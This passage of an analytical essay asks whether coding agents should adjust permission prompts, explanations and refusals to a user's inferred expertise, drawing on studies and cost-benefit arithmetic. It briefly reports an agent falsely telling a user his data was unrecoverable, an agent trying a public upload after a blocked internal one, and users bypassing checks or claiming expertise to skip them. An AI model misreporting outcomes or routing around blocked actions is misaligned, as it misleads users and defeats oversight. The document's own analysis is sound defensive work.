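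Following the agent in that trial wasn't a mistake, because both options were reasonable. Specialists might object much more strongly to deleting a table. But the result weakens the argument that experts can be trusted with looser defaults because they form an independent view of what they approve. Most of these specialists didn't form one, and many seem not to have noticed.

### Warnings and autopilots

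The same happens outside AI. Earlier research on computer security, which Salerno and colleagues review, found that people pay less attention to a warning the more often they see it. Akhawe and Felt's *Alice in Warningland* (2013), a large field study of browser warnings, suggests that technical skill does not protect against this. They had no direct measure of skill, so they looked at people who ran Linux or test versions of the browser, who are more technical than average. These people clicked through warnings about malware and phishing more often than other users.

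Malware written for Windows usually won't run on Linux, so a Linux user who ignores a malware warning may have judged the risk correctly. Skilled users may also be overconfident, or curious about the blocked page. The click data can't distinguish between these explanations, and a coding agent similarly can't tell why an engineer quickly approves a deletion. The engineer may know that the table is a disposable copy, or may not have read the command.

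Automation researchers have studied the same problem in people who monitor machines for a living, such as pilots. Complacency means checking an automated system less than its failure rate warrants, usually because the person is also doing other work. In a 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that it affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice doesn't cure it. A developer who answers email while an agent works is in much the same position. A more reliable agent makes complacency worse, because the developer goes longer without seeing a reason to check its work.

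### A different kind of supervision

Experience seems to change the kind of supervision more than the amount. As people gain experience with the tool, they pay less attention to individual commands and more to the plan, the run and the result. Programming experience and task expertise help them notice problems when they check the agent's work, but neither reliably makes them check, and familiarity, trust and deadlines all make checking less likely.

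Whether it is enough to check an agent's work afterwards depends on the mistake. If an agent writes a confusing function, an engineer can find it an hour later by reading the changes and use version control to restore the old one. For this kind of mistake, checking afterwards is at least as good as approving each edit, and far less tiresome. It also works for many security flaws, provided that somebody reads the code before the software goes live.

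Deleting the customer table, however, can take well under a second, so a user who watches the agent can't step in unless they see the command coming. Reviewing the result afterwards only shows that the table is gone. The way experienced users supervise is therefore weakest against actions that can't be undone. Those actions have to be checked before the command runs, and an approval prompt does little if the engineer accepts it out of habit.

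An agent could fairly safely relax its defaults for experts when edits are easy to reverse, but a user's experience is a poor reason to drop the protection around a live database. A beginner who hasn't yet seen hundreds of approval prompts may read one very carefully and still not understand it.

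## Do extra confirmations, explanations and refusals protect novices?

Suppose the agent correctly guesses that the florist can't tell a harmless database command from a disastrous one. That helps only if the agent can then do something that prevents harm. It could ask for confirmation more often, explain more, or refuse. Researchers have tested versions of all three, though mostly on people who can program, and in one case on people learning a word processor in the early 1980s.

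### Asking for confirmation

The largest test of whether people stop dangerous commands at a permission prompt is an experiment Anthropic published in August 2026, when it announced automated review as Claude Code's default. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt had changed, so approving it was harmless. Anthropic also ran automated review on the same commands.

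The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Automated review stopped 937, or 89%. The announcement also gives the number that only one of the two stopped, and the other cells follow by subtraction:

| | Review stopped it | Review let it through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a product already has automated review, an extra prompt for novices can only help with the commands that review let through. The testers caught six of those 116, so adding a person would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. People were a poor backup because they caught a smaller share of the commands that review missed (5%) than of the ones it caught (15%). Presumably some commands look harmless to both models and people.

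As the testers saw more prompts, their rate fell from about 17% to 5%, while the rate for automated review stayed flat. Some of that drop may be because people who click quickly were more likely to reach 50 prompts. But if it is mostly due to fatigue, extra confirmations could backfire, because an apparent novice who gets twice as many prompts would reach the fiftieth in half the time.

Anthropic was testing its own product, and it published the result to justify a decision about it. The counts cover only dangerous commands, so they don't show how many harmless ones the reviewer would have blocked, and a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose by clicking "allow". Someone with a shop's real customer records at stake might well be more careful, but even people who caught three times as many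 dangerous commands as these testers would miss about 60%.

The announcement doesn't break down results by expertise, so we don't know how the least experienced testers did. People who can't read a command seem unlikely to catch more bad ones than average unless they deny everything unfamiliar, which would keep the agent from getting much done. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people without software backgrounds and found that when users wrote their own rules, they had personally approved most of the overreach that got through.

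Teaching novices about the dangers may not fix this. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than developers who didn't. This gives no support to the hope that informed users read their prompts, though I wouldn't conclude that awareness makes people careless, since heavy users probably hear about more incidents and also approve more freely.

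### Switching the prompts off

A safety default protects users only while it is on. In June 2026, Anthropic found that 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule to auto-approve some shell commands. It reports that 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed anything run through a programming language such as Python. The second rule is nearly as loose, because a Python script can delete files as easily as a shell command. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

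Sixty-two percent of users had at some point either bypassed permissions altogether or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. Gusto, a payroll software company, adopted automated review because permission fatigue was making its engineers more likely to bypass the checks.

These figures describe people who use a command line, most of whom are probably more technical than the florist. A novice may never find the settings file, but "don't ask again" is a button on the prompt itself, and anyone used to dismissing cookie banners will know how to use it. Each extra prompt gives a novice another chance to click that button.

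### What a plan has that a prompt lacks

The same Claude Code users who approve nearly every prompt reject 39% of the agent's plans, so they can be critical of an agent in some situations.

This doesn't mean people are that much better at spotting danger in plans. A plan contains many decisions, and people may reject it because they dislike just one. Rejecting a plan is also the normal way to ask for changes, whereas most individual commands are fine to approve. The testers in the experiment saw their dangerous command in a prompt, so we don't know how many would have noticed "delete the customer table" as step four of a plan.

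But there are good reasons to expect plans to do better. A plan arrives once, before the work starts, when the user has no half-finished task to return to. It is usually in ordinary language and covers what people want to know. Salerno and colleagues found that users care about whether an action matches what they wanted, whether they can undo it, and whether they can work out afterwards what happened. Wu and colleagues found that developers step in when an agent has misunderstood the task, chosen an unsuitable approach or changed more than they requested. A plan shows all of these fairly well, unlike a line of shell code, which shows only what will run.

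The weakness of approving a plan at the start is that agents depart from their plans. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (2026) examines 30 public incidents involving three coding-agent products. Most often, the control was working but the person couldn't see what it covered, and usually noticed the problem only after the change had happened. Public incident reports probably over-represent late discoveries, because few people report a problem they stopped in time. Even so, a user who approved "tidy up the database" at the start may not know whether that approval covers a deletion an hour later.

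An agent that asks novices for confirmation should probably do so rarely, describe the outcome in plain words, and ask again at the step that can't be undone, rather than add more of the existing prompts.

### Explaining more

Agents already explain their work quite a lot. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people understand the code they end up with. In the study, 54 computer science students built a variant of tic-tac-toe as a web page. Half used an agent that edited their files directly, showed them each edit to accept or reject, and summarised its work. The other half used a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Afterwards, everyone answered questions about their own code, such as which functions it contained, what a given piece was for, and what would happen if that piece changed.

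The students with the agent finished faster and produced more accurate pages, but they understood their code less. The gap in comprehension was more than 0.8 standard deviations, which is large by the usual conventions. The summaries and displayed edits didn't make up for not writing the code. Balepur and colleagues didn't test the agent without them, so these features may still have helped somewhat.

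The students had taken a quiz on web programming beforehand. Among those who used the agent, students with low scores turned in pages about as good as those of students with high scores, but understood their own pages less. This makes novices harder to protect, because a working page doesn't show whether the student understands it.

How the students handled the agent's edits mattered too:

| What the student did with edits | Students | Comprehension | Earlier quiz |
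|---|---|---|---|
| Sent another request, which accepted them automatically | 6 | 62% | 60% |
| Rejected them or changed them by hand | 15 | 66% | 68% |
| Accepted them all with one click | 20 | 66% | 67% |
| Accepted them file by file | 7 | 78% | 71% |

Students could do several of these, so the numbers add up to more than 27. The students who went file by file understood the most, but they also knew the most to begin with, and even they understood less than the chatbot group did on average.

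When students were grouped by type of request, the six who asked the agent to explain the code had the lowest comprehension, at 64%, even though they had done fine on the earlier quiz. With only six students, this could be noise, or they may have asked because they were already lost. Students whose code had a higher proportion of comments, the notes that explain code to a reader, also understood it less. I think both results are weak evidence, but neither suggests that more explanatory text reliably improves understanding.

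The students' own remarks suggest a simpler problem, that people don't read what they don't feel they need. Two saw no reason to review the changes because they could see the page working. One rarely reviewed anything, but admitted this would be "detrimental in the long run". The students had about five years of coding experience on average, and most were studying for advanced degrees. A florist with a shop to run has even less reason to read the code.

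A better format may not help much. In *Vibe-GUIDE*, Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues (2026) built a live diagram that shows the parts of a project in plain language and highlights the ones the agent has just changed. They compared eight developers who had the diagram with eight who had only the chat. Median comprehension of the features they built was 6.0 points out of 16 with the diagram and 5.5 without, which is almost no difference. The diagram group earned more of its points on how the parts fit together and fewer on where the code was. It also trusted the agent slightly less, which may be healthy.

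All eight developers with the diagram said they had accepted at least some changes without properly checking them. The diagram marked which parts had changed on 19 occasions, and the developers looked into one of those parts before their next request on only nine of them. The tests were visibly passing, which gave the developers some reason not to look. A study of 16 people could easily miss a moderate benefit. All 16 also had at least two years of programming experience, so beginners might respond differently.

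### When help gets in the way

Education research gives a better reason to explain more to novices, and a reason not to do it for everyone. The expertise reversal effect occurs when support that helps beginners holds back people who already know the subject. Learning & the Brain's *One Size Doesn't Fit All* describes a 2025 meta-analysis of the effect by Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod, which pooled 60 studies with almost 6,000 participants. Learners with little prior knowledge learned more from teaching with a lot of support, by about half a standard deviation, while those with a lot of prior knowledge learned more from teaching with little support, by about 0.43 standard deviations.

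Kalyuga (2007), in *Expertise Reversal Effect and Its Implications for Learner-Tailored Instruction*, explains this through the limits of working memory, which can hold only a few new pieces of information at a time. Beginners have no stored knowledge to organise those pieces, so they need outside guidance to do it. Experts already have that knowledge in long-term memory. If they also get detailed guidance, they use up attention matching it against what they know, for no gain.

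This is the strongest evidence that explanations should differ between users, but it concerns learning from lessons, and the florist isn't taking a course. An engineer can skip two sentences about a deletion in a couple of seconds, which takes far less effort than working through a chapter of material they already know. The effect would matter more if the agent turned every step into a tutorial, because the engineer might then skim past an important warning.

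Kalyuga also defines expertise narrowly, as the ability to perform fluently on one specific class of tasks. By this definition, even a preschool child can be an expert at folding paper. To apply the research properly, an agent would need to know whether this user understands database deletion. Whether they seem technical in general is a poor substitute, as the accountant with the bank key showed.

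None of these studies tested the explanation that a novice most needs before a risky step, such as a plain warning that the next command permanently deletes the customers' addresses and that no backup exists. I expect that warning to help far more than an explanation of the code, because the florist can judge it. But the agent has to be right. Replit's agent told Jason Lemkin that his data was unrecoverable when it wasn't. An agent that wrongly assured a novice that a backup existed would be worse than one that explained nothing.

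### Blocking the risky functions

The classic experiments on blocking beginners' mistakes come from IBM. John Carroll and colleagues saw people who were learning a commercial word processor get into trouble by wandering into its advanced functions. They then made a training version that looked identical, including its menus, but blocked the choices that led to the seven or eight worst errors. A learner who picked a blocked choice saw a message that it was not available on the training system, and could pick something else.

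Carroll (1983), in *Presentation and Form in User Interface Architecture*, reports that learners using a training version of a program, which blocked some errors, started typing in less than half the time taken by the best group using the full version. By the end, they could type and print a simple letter more than twice as fast. The share of time they spent on errors also fell almost 50% further than it did for the other learners. More than 90% of this improvement came from errors that the training version didn't block, so they seem to have learned how the program worked. They also did better on a test of its concepts.

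In *Training wheels in a user interface* (1984), Carroll and Caroline Carrithers add that learners with the full version spent almost a quarter of their time recovering from the errors that the training version made impossible. In *Blocking Learner Error States in a Training-Wheels System*, they found that the training version helped both when people learned by doing and when they learned from a book.

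I don't think this carries over well to coding agents. The IBM team blocked functions that a beginner didn't need for typing a letter, but the florist has asked for the deletion and the launch, so blocking them means not doing the job. The team could also list the worst errors in advance because a word processor has a fixed set of menus, whereas an agent can destroy a table with a database command, a script, or a click in a web host's control panel. Finally, the IBM learners chose the wrong function themselves and saw what happened, but a block teaches the florist little when the agent chooses the command.

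Carroll's team studied the switch from the training-wheels version to the full version only once, and in that case the researchers told people when to switch. A coding agent would have to work out for itself when a user was no longer a novice.

In *Training Wheels for the Command Line* (2005), Herrera and Ward studied a setting closer to a coding agent's. They added menus, examples and error messages to the Unix command line for 22 students, most of whom had little or no experience with it. Most students preferred this to working from a book, and they seemed to learn a bit more, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The system caught incorrect and incomplete commands, which wouldn't have protected anyone from a valid command that deletes the wrong files.

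Balepur and colleagues suggest another kind of refusal. An agent could respond to a low-effort request by nudging the user to review the code and rewrite the request in technical terms before the agent continues. This might be good for computer science students, who are supposed to be learning, but it would block the florist, who doesn't know the technical terms.

### What a refused user does next

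The people in Carroll's experiments were stuck with the word processor in front of them. Someone whose coding agent says no has plenty of other options:

- They can run the command by hand. They may have it already, in the agent's own message, and any chatbot can supply it.
- They can loosen the agent's settings, or open a different agent.
- They can ask again in other words, or claim to be a database engineer.
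- They can ask somebody who knows, or drop the idea.

The designer was hoping for only the last of these. Running the command by hand is arguably the worst, because the florist's own terminal has no sandbox or reviewer, and the agent has no chance to make a copy first. Anthropic accepts this risk for the few things that Claude Code's reviewer never approves, such as sending secrets to an outside destination. That seems reasonable, because a leak can't be undone and few people have a good reason to send secrets out. Deleting a table is different, because many people have a good reason to do it.

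It is unclear how often refused novices take each route. The bypass figures above are a warning, but they describe a mostly technical group reacting to prompts, which interrupt users rather than refuse them. Novices might be more likely to accept a refusal, or might not know that other routes exist, but a deadline might push them to look for a way around it.

The agent can also look for another route. In one incident at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude then tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. Automated review stopped it. But after three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If the user is a novice, the decision in the riskiest sessions, where the reviewer keeps objecting, ends up with the person least able to make it.

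### The florist's request under each measure

Suppose the table in the florist's message, "clear out the old customer table and put the new version live", is on the live system with no backup.

With extra confirmations, the florist might see a dozen prompts for steps such as reading the project, installing a package and running the tests. The ninth contains `DROP TABLE customers_old`. The first eight looked just as cryptic and were harmless, so the florist clicks "allow" again. The florist would be much more likely to catch a mistake if the agent asked a single question, "Do you want me to permanently delete the list of 2,300 former customers?" A florist who only wanted to delete last year's spare copy would then see that the agent had misunderstood.

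An explanation helps if the florist misunderstands what deletion does. Someone who assumed that there was a recycle bin will stop when they read that there isn't one. But if they believe that the old table is no longer used, when the order page still looks up delivery addresses in it, they will understand the warning and still approve the deletion. The agent can prevent this only by checking what else uses the table.

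Now suppose the agent refuses, two days before Valentine's Day. The florist needs the new site, so they log in to their web host, find the table in the control panel, and delete it. The agent could instead refuse only the irreversible part. It could make a dated copy of the table, check that the copy opens, and then clear the original and launch the site. The florist gets what they asked for and can undo the deletion for as long as the copy exists, even if they never read the agent's messages. The agent still has to tell them about the copy, in case they were clearing the table to erase someone's data.

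## How well can an agent tell a novice from an expert?

The last section assumed that the agent had correctly guessed the florist was a novice. But the florist and the database engineer typed the same twelve words, so an agent that looked only at the request would have to rate their expertise the same. To distinguish them, it needs other evidence, such as the rest of the conversation, the files in the project or the way the person types.

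### Rating users from whole sessions

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people, recorded between October 2025 and April 2026. A model read the transcript of each session and rated the user's apparent expertise on a five-point scale from novice to expert. It looked for three signals:

- how precisely the user frames their directions
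- what the user asks Claude to verify
- whether the user tends to correct Claude, or Claude tends to correct the user

The rating applies to the task, not the person. By Anthropic's definition, a senior engineer asking a first question about the programming language Rust is a beginner. An accountant who has never used Python is an expert if they can tell Claude exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce and then catch the month-end case it gets wrong.

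These ratings predicted how sessions ended. Other classifiers judged from the same transcripts whether the user got what they wanted and whether there was hard evidence of it, such as passing tests, saved work or the user saying so. Sessions that met both conditions counted as "verified success". Novice-rated sessions reached it 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for sessions rated intermediate or higher. Among sessions that hit trouble, 19% of the novice-rated ones ended in failure with no code written, compared with 5–7% of the rest. Anthropic compared sessions with the same kind of work, estimated value, month, subject and broad type of occupation, so experts picking easier jobs doesn't fully explain the gap.

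The gap may partly come from how it was measured, though, because expertise and success were rated from the same transcripts. A user who asks Claude to run the tests scores well on the second signal, and passing tests then count as evidence of success. Similarly, a model that reads about a confused user making no progress will probably mark down both the user and the outcome. The gap remains under a looser measure that needs no hard evidence. On that measure, 77% of novice-rated sessions succeeded at least partially, compared with 91–92% of sessions rated intermediate or above, but a model judged that from the transcript too. A cleaner test would rate users on their opening messages and then check whether the rating predicted how the rest of the session went.

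The accuracy of the ratings is also hard to judge. Anthropic reports that its classifiers agree with a strong reference model on "the majority of sessions". On a five-level scale, that still leaves room for a lot of disagreement, and the same confident prose could mislead both models. Anthropic also checked some classifications against automatic logs. Agreement was over 90% for one of them, whether a session had changed any code, but logs can't verify expertise ratings because they don't record what a user knows.

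Human readers might not be able to judge a user's expertise reliably either. Anthropic warns that the sessions may be too long and complex for human labels to serve as ground truth. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) compared four sets of labels for 29 programming conversations, marking which of 11 misconceptions each user seemed to hold. Agreement was 0.52, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Some of the disagreement arose because the evidence was a single sentence in a very long conversation.

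Timing is the bigger problem for a safety default. Anthropic's model rated sessions after they had finished, but an agent has to judge the user's expertise before it does something like delete a table. A typical session contains about four messages from the user, and each sets off around ten actions. The agent will therefore often take about ten actions when it has seen only one message from the user and neither has yet corrected the other.

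### Guessing from a single message

*Clarify User Expertise* (Cao and Huang, 2026) tested how consistently a model guesses a user's expertise from one message. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, was given the same question five times and picked one of five expertise levels or "unknown" each time. On difficult exam questions from many subjects, agreement between the runs was only 0.41 on the same kind of scale, and 28% of the answers were "unknown". On school science questions, agreement was 0.31, and 83% of the answers were "unknown".

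These were exam questions with no real user behind them, so "unknown" was arguably the right answer every time. The experiment therefore can't measure accuracy, but it suggests that a model will often name a level anyway, then name a different one on the next run. An agent built this way might ask the florist for confirmation on Monday and skip it on Tuesday for the same request. Taking a majority vote over several runs raised agreement to 0.85, but as Cao and Huang point out, voting makes the answer more consistent without adding any information about the user.

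In *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?* (2025), Li, Zhang and colleagues analysed queries that real users of known expertise had sent to an AI assistant for business software, 781 from intermediate users and 417 from experts. They tried four cues to expertise: sentence length, jargon, readability, and a language model's classification. They adapted the prompt for the language model from one that Palta and colleagues had written to rate users of Microsoft's Bing Chat.

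All four cues differed significantly between the groups on average, but they would sort individuals poorly. Experts wrote 11.0 words per sentence and intermediates 9.7. The language model scored each query 0 for novice, 1 for intermediate or 2 for expert. The experts' queries averaged 0.53, so the model must have rated at least 47% of them as novice. Experts used an average of 0.19 of the product's technical terms per query, so at least four in five of their queries contained none.

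When Li and colleagues later tested a tailored assistant on people, they worked out the level from what participants said about their roles and experience, not from these cues, partly to keep classification errors out of the results.

Asking seems to help a lot. Cao and Huang built a system that questions the user before settling on a level of expertise. With an average of 1.2 rounds of questions, its accuracy was nearly three times as high. It learned what to ask by practising on simulated users, each played by a language model with part of the relevant knowledge hidden. Real users' knowledge is likely to be less neatly divided, and a florist who wants to launch a website may not want to answer questions first.

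### Ten answers from the same person

The highest published accuracy comes from a system that monitors people's typing. In *ExPerT*, Park, Tark and Gong (2026) had 40 students research topics in chemistry, computer science and business with a chatbot. Before sending each question, the students rated their familiarity with its topic from novice to expert, producing 1,270 rated questions.

ExPerT gives a language model the text of a question and a summary of the keystrokes for each word, including how long the person held each key, the gaps between keys and the number of deletions. People who know a subject tend to type its technical terms faster and more evenly. The model also receives ten other questions from the same person, with the person's own ratings. The model takes a baseline from those ten and normally moves at most one level up or down. Asking for a definition pushes the rating down,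 and asking about an edge case can push it up. Hesitating over a technical term also lowers the rating, but smooth typing alone can't raise it.

ExPerT was off by 0.398 levels on average, while the best earlier method was off by 1.162. This sounds like a breakthrough, until you look at how the students rated themselves. They gave "novice" for 651 questions, "beginner" for 245, "intermediate" for 209, "proficient" for 120 and "expert" for 45. A program that ignored its input and always answered "novice" would be off by one level for the beginners, two for the intermediates, and so on:

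(245 × 1 + 209 × 2 + 120 × 3 + 45 × 4) ÷ 1,270 = 1,203 ÷ 1,270 ≈ 0.95

So a program that has learned nothing beats every earlier method. The next table adds mean squared error, which penalises big mistakes more heavily. The two "always" rows can be calculated from the label counts.

| Method | Uses ten rated questions from the same person | Mean error | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExPerT (text and keystrokes) | Yes | 0.398 | 0.698 |
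| Text only | Yes | 0.488 | 0.858 |
| Keystrokes only | Yes | 0.790 | 1.600 |
| Always "novice" | No | 0.947 | 2.269 |
| Always "beginner" | No | 0.972 | 1.374 |
| In-Dialogue Learning, the best earlier method | No | 1.162 | 1.885 |
| Palta and colleagues' prompt | No | 1.307 | 2.406 |

Always answering "beginner" beats the earlier methods on both measures. The comparison is approximate, because some of those methods rate users over a longer stretch of conversation. Palta's prompt, for instance, rated all of a student's questions on a task together, and Park and colleagues scored it against the student's combined ratings. The prompt rated most people "intermediate", which lowers its score when half the correct answers are "novice".

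ExPerT clearly beats the constant guesses. But the text-only version already got down to 0.488 with the ten rated questions, and adding keystrokes lowered that by only another 0.09. Much of the improvement may therefore come from the ratings. Someone who has called themselves a novice ten times will probably do so again, and the baselines don't include the obvious comparison, a program that repeats the person's usual answer.

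A coding agent has no such ratings for a new user. When Park and colleagues replaced the ten questions with ones from other people, the results got worse, and they warn that ExPerT may be less reliable for users without a history. To get that history, the agent would have to ask the florist to rate their own knowledge ten times, which isn't really inferring expertise.

The average also hides some large mistakes. Given the two error figures in the table, between 2.5% and 15% of ExPerT's guesses must have been wrong by two levels or more. Accuracy was lowest for experts. Park and colleagues report an F1 score for each level, which combines the share of users at that level who were correctly identified with the share of guesses of that level that were correct. A perfect score is 1, and ExPerT scored 0.86 for novices and 0.43 for experts. The expert score is rough because it rests on only 45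 questions, but an agent that relaxed its safety defaults for experts would be relying on the label that ExPerT gets wrong most often.

All of this treats the students' self-ratings as correct. Those ratings had some basis, since self-described novices averaged between 5.1 and 5.8 on a nine-question quiz after the tasks, while those who rated themselves proficient or expert averaged over 7. Still, a quarter of the people Fawzy and colleagues asked twice about their experience changed their answer within a month. *Evidence-Traceable Dynamic Interviewer Architecture for Expertise-Adaptive Qualitative Interviews Using Local LLMs* (2026) also compares a model's ratings with people's self-ratings, and treats the self-ratings as a reference point that could be too high or too low.

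ExPerT's guesses look good enough for choosing how to word an answer. Sixteen of the students came back to rate new answers to their old questions. They gave 3.98 out of 5 to answers fitted to ExPerT's guess, 4.01 to answers fitted to their own rating, and 3.59 to answers fitted to neither. But wrongly skipping a check on a live database can do much more harm than pitching a paragraph about chemistry at slightly the wrong level.

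### Who gets misread

Experts are often terse. One student in the ExPerT study, a self-described expert, asked the chatbot for everything it knew about two scheduling algorithms. The text-only version of ExPerT treated this broad request as a sign of inexperience and rated the student a novice. The student typed fluently, and the version that included keystrokes correctly rated the student an expert. Engineers write to coding agents in much the same way, and either a novice or an expert could write "fix the login thing".

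Novices, meanwhile, can borrow jargon. Another student typed a string of accounting terms that closely matched the headings of the assigned task. ExPerT still rated the student a novice, partly because the student made many corrections while typing, including 39 backspaces on the word "accounting". But Park and colleagues had disabled copy and paste, and pasted text would have left no corrections to count.

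People often paste text into coding agents, and another AI may have written it. Suppose the florist asks a chatbot to write the instruction. The chatbot could include the table's exact name, an ordered list of steps and a requirement to run the tests before going live. That instruction would do well on the first two of Anthropic's signals, precision and verification, even though the florist understood none of it. Corrections are harder to get from a chatbot, but the florist could paste in the agent's reply and send back the corrections the chatbot writes.

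An engineer working in a second language may write short, plain sentences and hesitate over spelling. Li's measure counts the plain sentences against them, and ExPerT could count the hesitation against them too. Park and colleagues note that typing also varies with tiredness, unfamiliar keyboards and motor impairments, and acknowledge that this makes keystrokes a fairness problem as well as a noisy signal.

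Some people know one field and are new to another. A database engineer building a first phone app will ask basic questions about buttons and screens. An agent that concluded the engineer was a novice would be right about the app, but it might then explain what deleting a table does. An agent can also make the opposite mistake and assume that expertise in one field carries over to another. In one of ExPerT's published examples, the model counted a student's earlier finance questions towards the baseline when rating a chemistry question.

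Shared accounts would make any method that relies on history less reliable. If the florist's nephew studies computer science and set up the shop's website, the account may hold weeks of competent requests before the florist first uses it. Typing rhythm could reveal the switch, since Park and colleagues found that it differs significantly between individuals. But an agent that can detect a new typist this way can also identify people by how they type, which most users probably wouldn't want.

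Finally, some users will lie about their expertise. The students had nothing to gain by calling themselves experts, but once a claim of expertise means fewer permission prompts, users who find the prompts annoying have a reason to lie, and "I'm a database administrator, skip the checks" takes five seconds to type. Relying on subtler cues would only work until somebody posted a paragraph that reliably produces an expert rating. Users can therefore deliberately cause the mistakes that make an agent too relaxed, while those that make it too cautious, such as misreading a terse engineer, are mostly accidental.

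### An expert at the wrong thing

Even a perfect rating might not help, because these methods mostly measure task expertise. Anthropic would rate the accountant with the ledger an expert, which is correct for its purpose of explaining who gets good results. But that accountant may also paste the firm's bank key into the script, and an agent that relaxed its defaults for experts would do so in this case too. The agent would also take more actions before the accountant next checked its work, since each message leads to about 12 actions in expert-rated sessions and about five in novice-rated ones.

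Success is an equally poor guide to a user's expertise. People outside software occupations reached verified success in 26% of their sessions, close to the 30% for people in them. But success here means that users got what they set out to get, so a customer page that any visitor can read may still count. We therefore can't use the link between expertise and success to identify who would notice an exposed key or stop at a `DROP TABLE` command.

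An agent could try to estimate programming experience instead. Anthropic has a second classifier that infers users' occupations from the project's background notes, file names, documents and vocabulary, and it reached a conclusion for about 70% of sessions. It deliberately doesn't count coding itself as a sign that someone codes for a living. A similar classifier could look for version control, tests and a working backup script, which seem more relevant to a deletion than the user's prose style. But the agent or someone else may have created all of those. Occupation is also only loosely related to what someone knows about a particular command, as the loss of Grigorev's course database showed.

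For the florist's request, the agent only needs to know whether the florist understands what the next command will do to this table. A test of this would show people commands from their own projects, ask them to predict the results, and compare their predictions with what happens. The ratings in Anthropic's study came from a model's impressions and those in ExPerT from students' views of themselves, so neither can replace such a test. The agent could run a small version of it by asking the florist where they expect to find the former customers' addresses tomorrow. The answer "in the recycle bin" would show that the florist misunderstands the command, however professional the request sounded.

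## When does the benefit outweigh the wrong guesses?

A weak suspicion that the florist is a novice is enough to justify extra care if a wrong guess would delay an engineer by ten seconds and a right one would save a shop's customer list. But if the extra care consists of a dozen prompts that nobody reads, it doesn't help even when the agent is certain. The accuracy an agent needs therefore depends on the precaution, and simple arithmetic shows how.

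### The rule for one user

Suppose the agent is considering one cautious measure, such as stopping to go over a backup with the user. Let b be the net benefit to a novice, meaning the minutes of work the measure saves on average, minus the minutes it takes. Let c be the minutes it costs an expert. If the user is a novice with probability p, the measure gains p × b on average and loses (1 − p) × c. It is worth applying when

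p × b > (1 − p) × c

Adding p × c to both sides gives p × (b + c) > c, so the condition becomes

p > c / (b + c)

If extra care saves a novice 4 minutes and delays an expert by 2, the agent should take it when the chance that the user is a novice is above 2/6, or one third. That includes some users who are probably experts. If extra care saves a novice 38 minutes, the threshold falls to 5%, and if it saves only half a minute, the threshold rises to 80%.

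The rule only makes sense when b and c are both positive. If the measure wastes novices' time as well as experts', the agent shouldn't use it, however likely the user is to be a novice. If experts also benefit, the agent should apply it to everyone and doesn't need to guess.

### A thousand users

A company choosing a default has to consider all its users. It can have the agent take extra care with nobody, with everybody, or only with the people the agent flags as novices. To compare these policies, suppose there are 300 novices and 700 experts, and the agent classifies 80% of each group correctly. Extra care delays an expert by 2 minutes.

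The agent flags 240 of the novices and misses 60. It also wrongly flags 140 of the experts, who lose 280 minutes between them. Caution for everybody reaches all 300 novices but costs the experts 1,400 minutes. These are the total minutes gained or lost under each policy:

| Net benefit per novice | Nobody | Everybody | Flagged users only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0 | −1,100 | −40 |
| 4 minutes | 0 | −200 | 680 |
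| 10 minutes | 0 | 1,600 | 2,120 |
| 30 minutes | 0 | 7,600 | 6,920 |

Adapting to expertise works better than giving no one extra caution when 240b is more than 280, so b must be above about 1.2 minutes. It works better than giving everyone extra caution when the 60 missed novices lose less in total than the 1,120 minutes saved by the 560 correctly identified experts, so b must also be below about 18.7 minutes. The agent does better with no extra caution if b is below this range, and with extra caution for everyone if b is above it.

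The rule for one user gives the same limits. Of the 380 people the agent flags, 63% are novices, compared with 10% of the 620 it doesn't flag. Adapting makes sense only when the threshold falls between those two percentages. Otherwise, the right decision is the same for both groups.

The gains within this range are small. Adapting does best relative to the other two policies when b is about 4.7 minutes, where it beats both by 840 minutes across a thousand people, or about 50 seconds each. This gain has to outweigh the work of building the classifier and any harm not counted in lost minutes.

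The result also depends heavily on accuracy. At 90%, adapting is better when b is between half a minute and 42 minutes. At 60%, the range shrinks to between 3.1 and 7 minutes, and at 50%, which is no better than chance, it disappears. After one short message, an agent's accuracy may well be closer to 60% than to 80%.

Adding up minutes like this treats 600 engineers losing two minutes each as no better or worse than one florist losing 20 hours. Most people would probably think the florist's loss is worse, since it could ruin a week, while the engineers would barely notice theirs. Anyone who agrees should give the novice's loss extra weight, which raises b and strengthens the case for caution for everybody.

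### Where the benefit comes from

So far b has been a number out of thin air. It breaks down like this:

b = (chance of harm) × (size of the loss) × (chance that the measure prevents it) − (the novice's own lost time)

Suppose a novice has a 1 in 200 chance of losing 20 hours (1,200 minutes) of work, which is an expected loss of 6 minutes. If the measure takes 2 minutes and always prevents the loss, b is 6 − 2 = 4 minutes, and adapting is the better choice.

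Now suppose the measure is an ordinary permission prompt. Anthropic's paid testers stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands, and at that rate the prompt saves a novice 0.8 minutes but takes 2. The benefit is about minus 1.2 minutes, so novices would be better off without it. With these numbers, a measure has to prevent a third of the losses to save novices as much time as it takes, and a bit over half before adapting to inferred expertise is better than applying the measure to no one.

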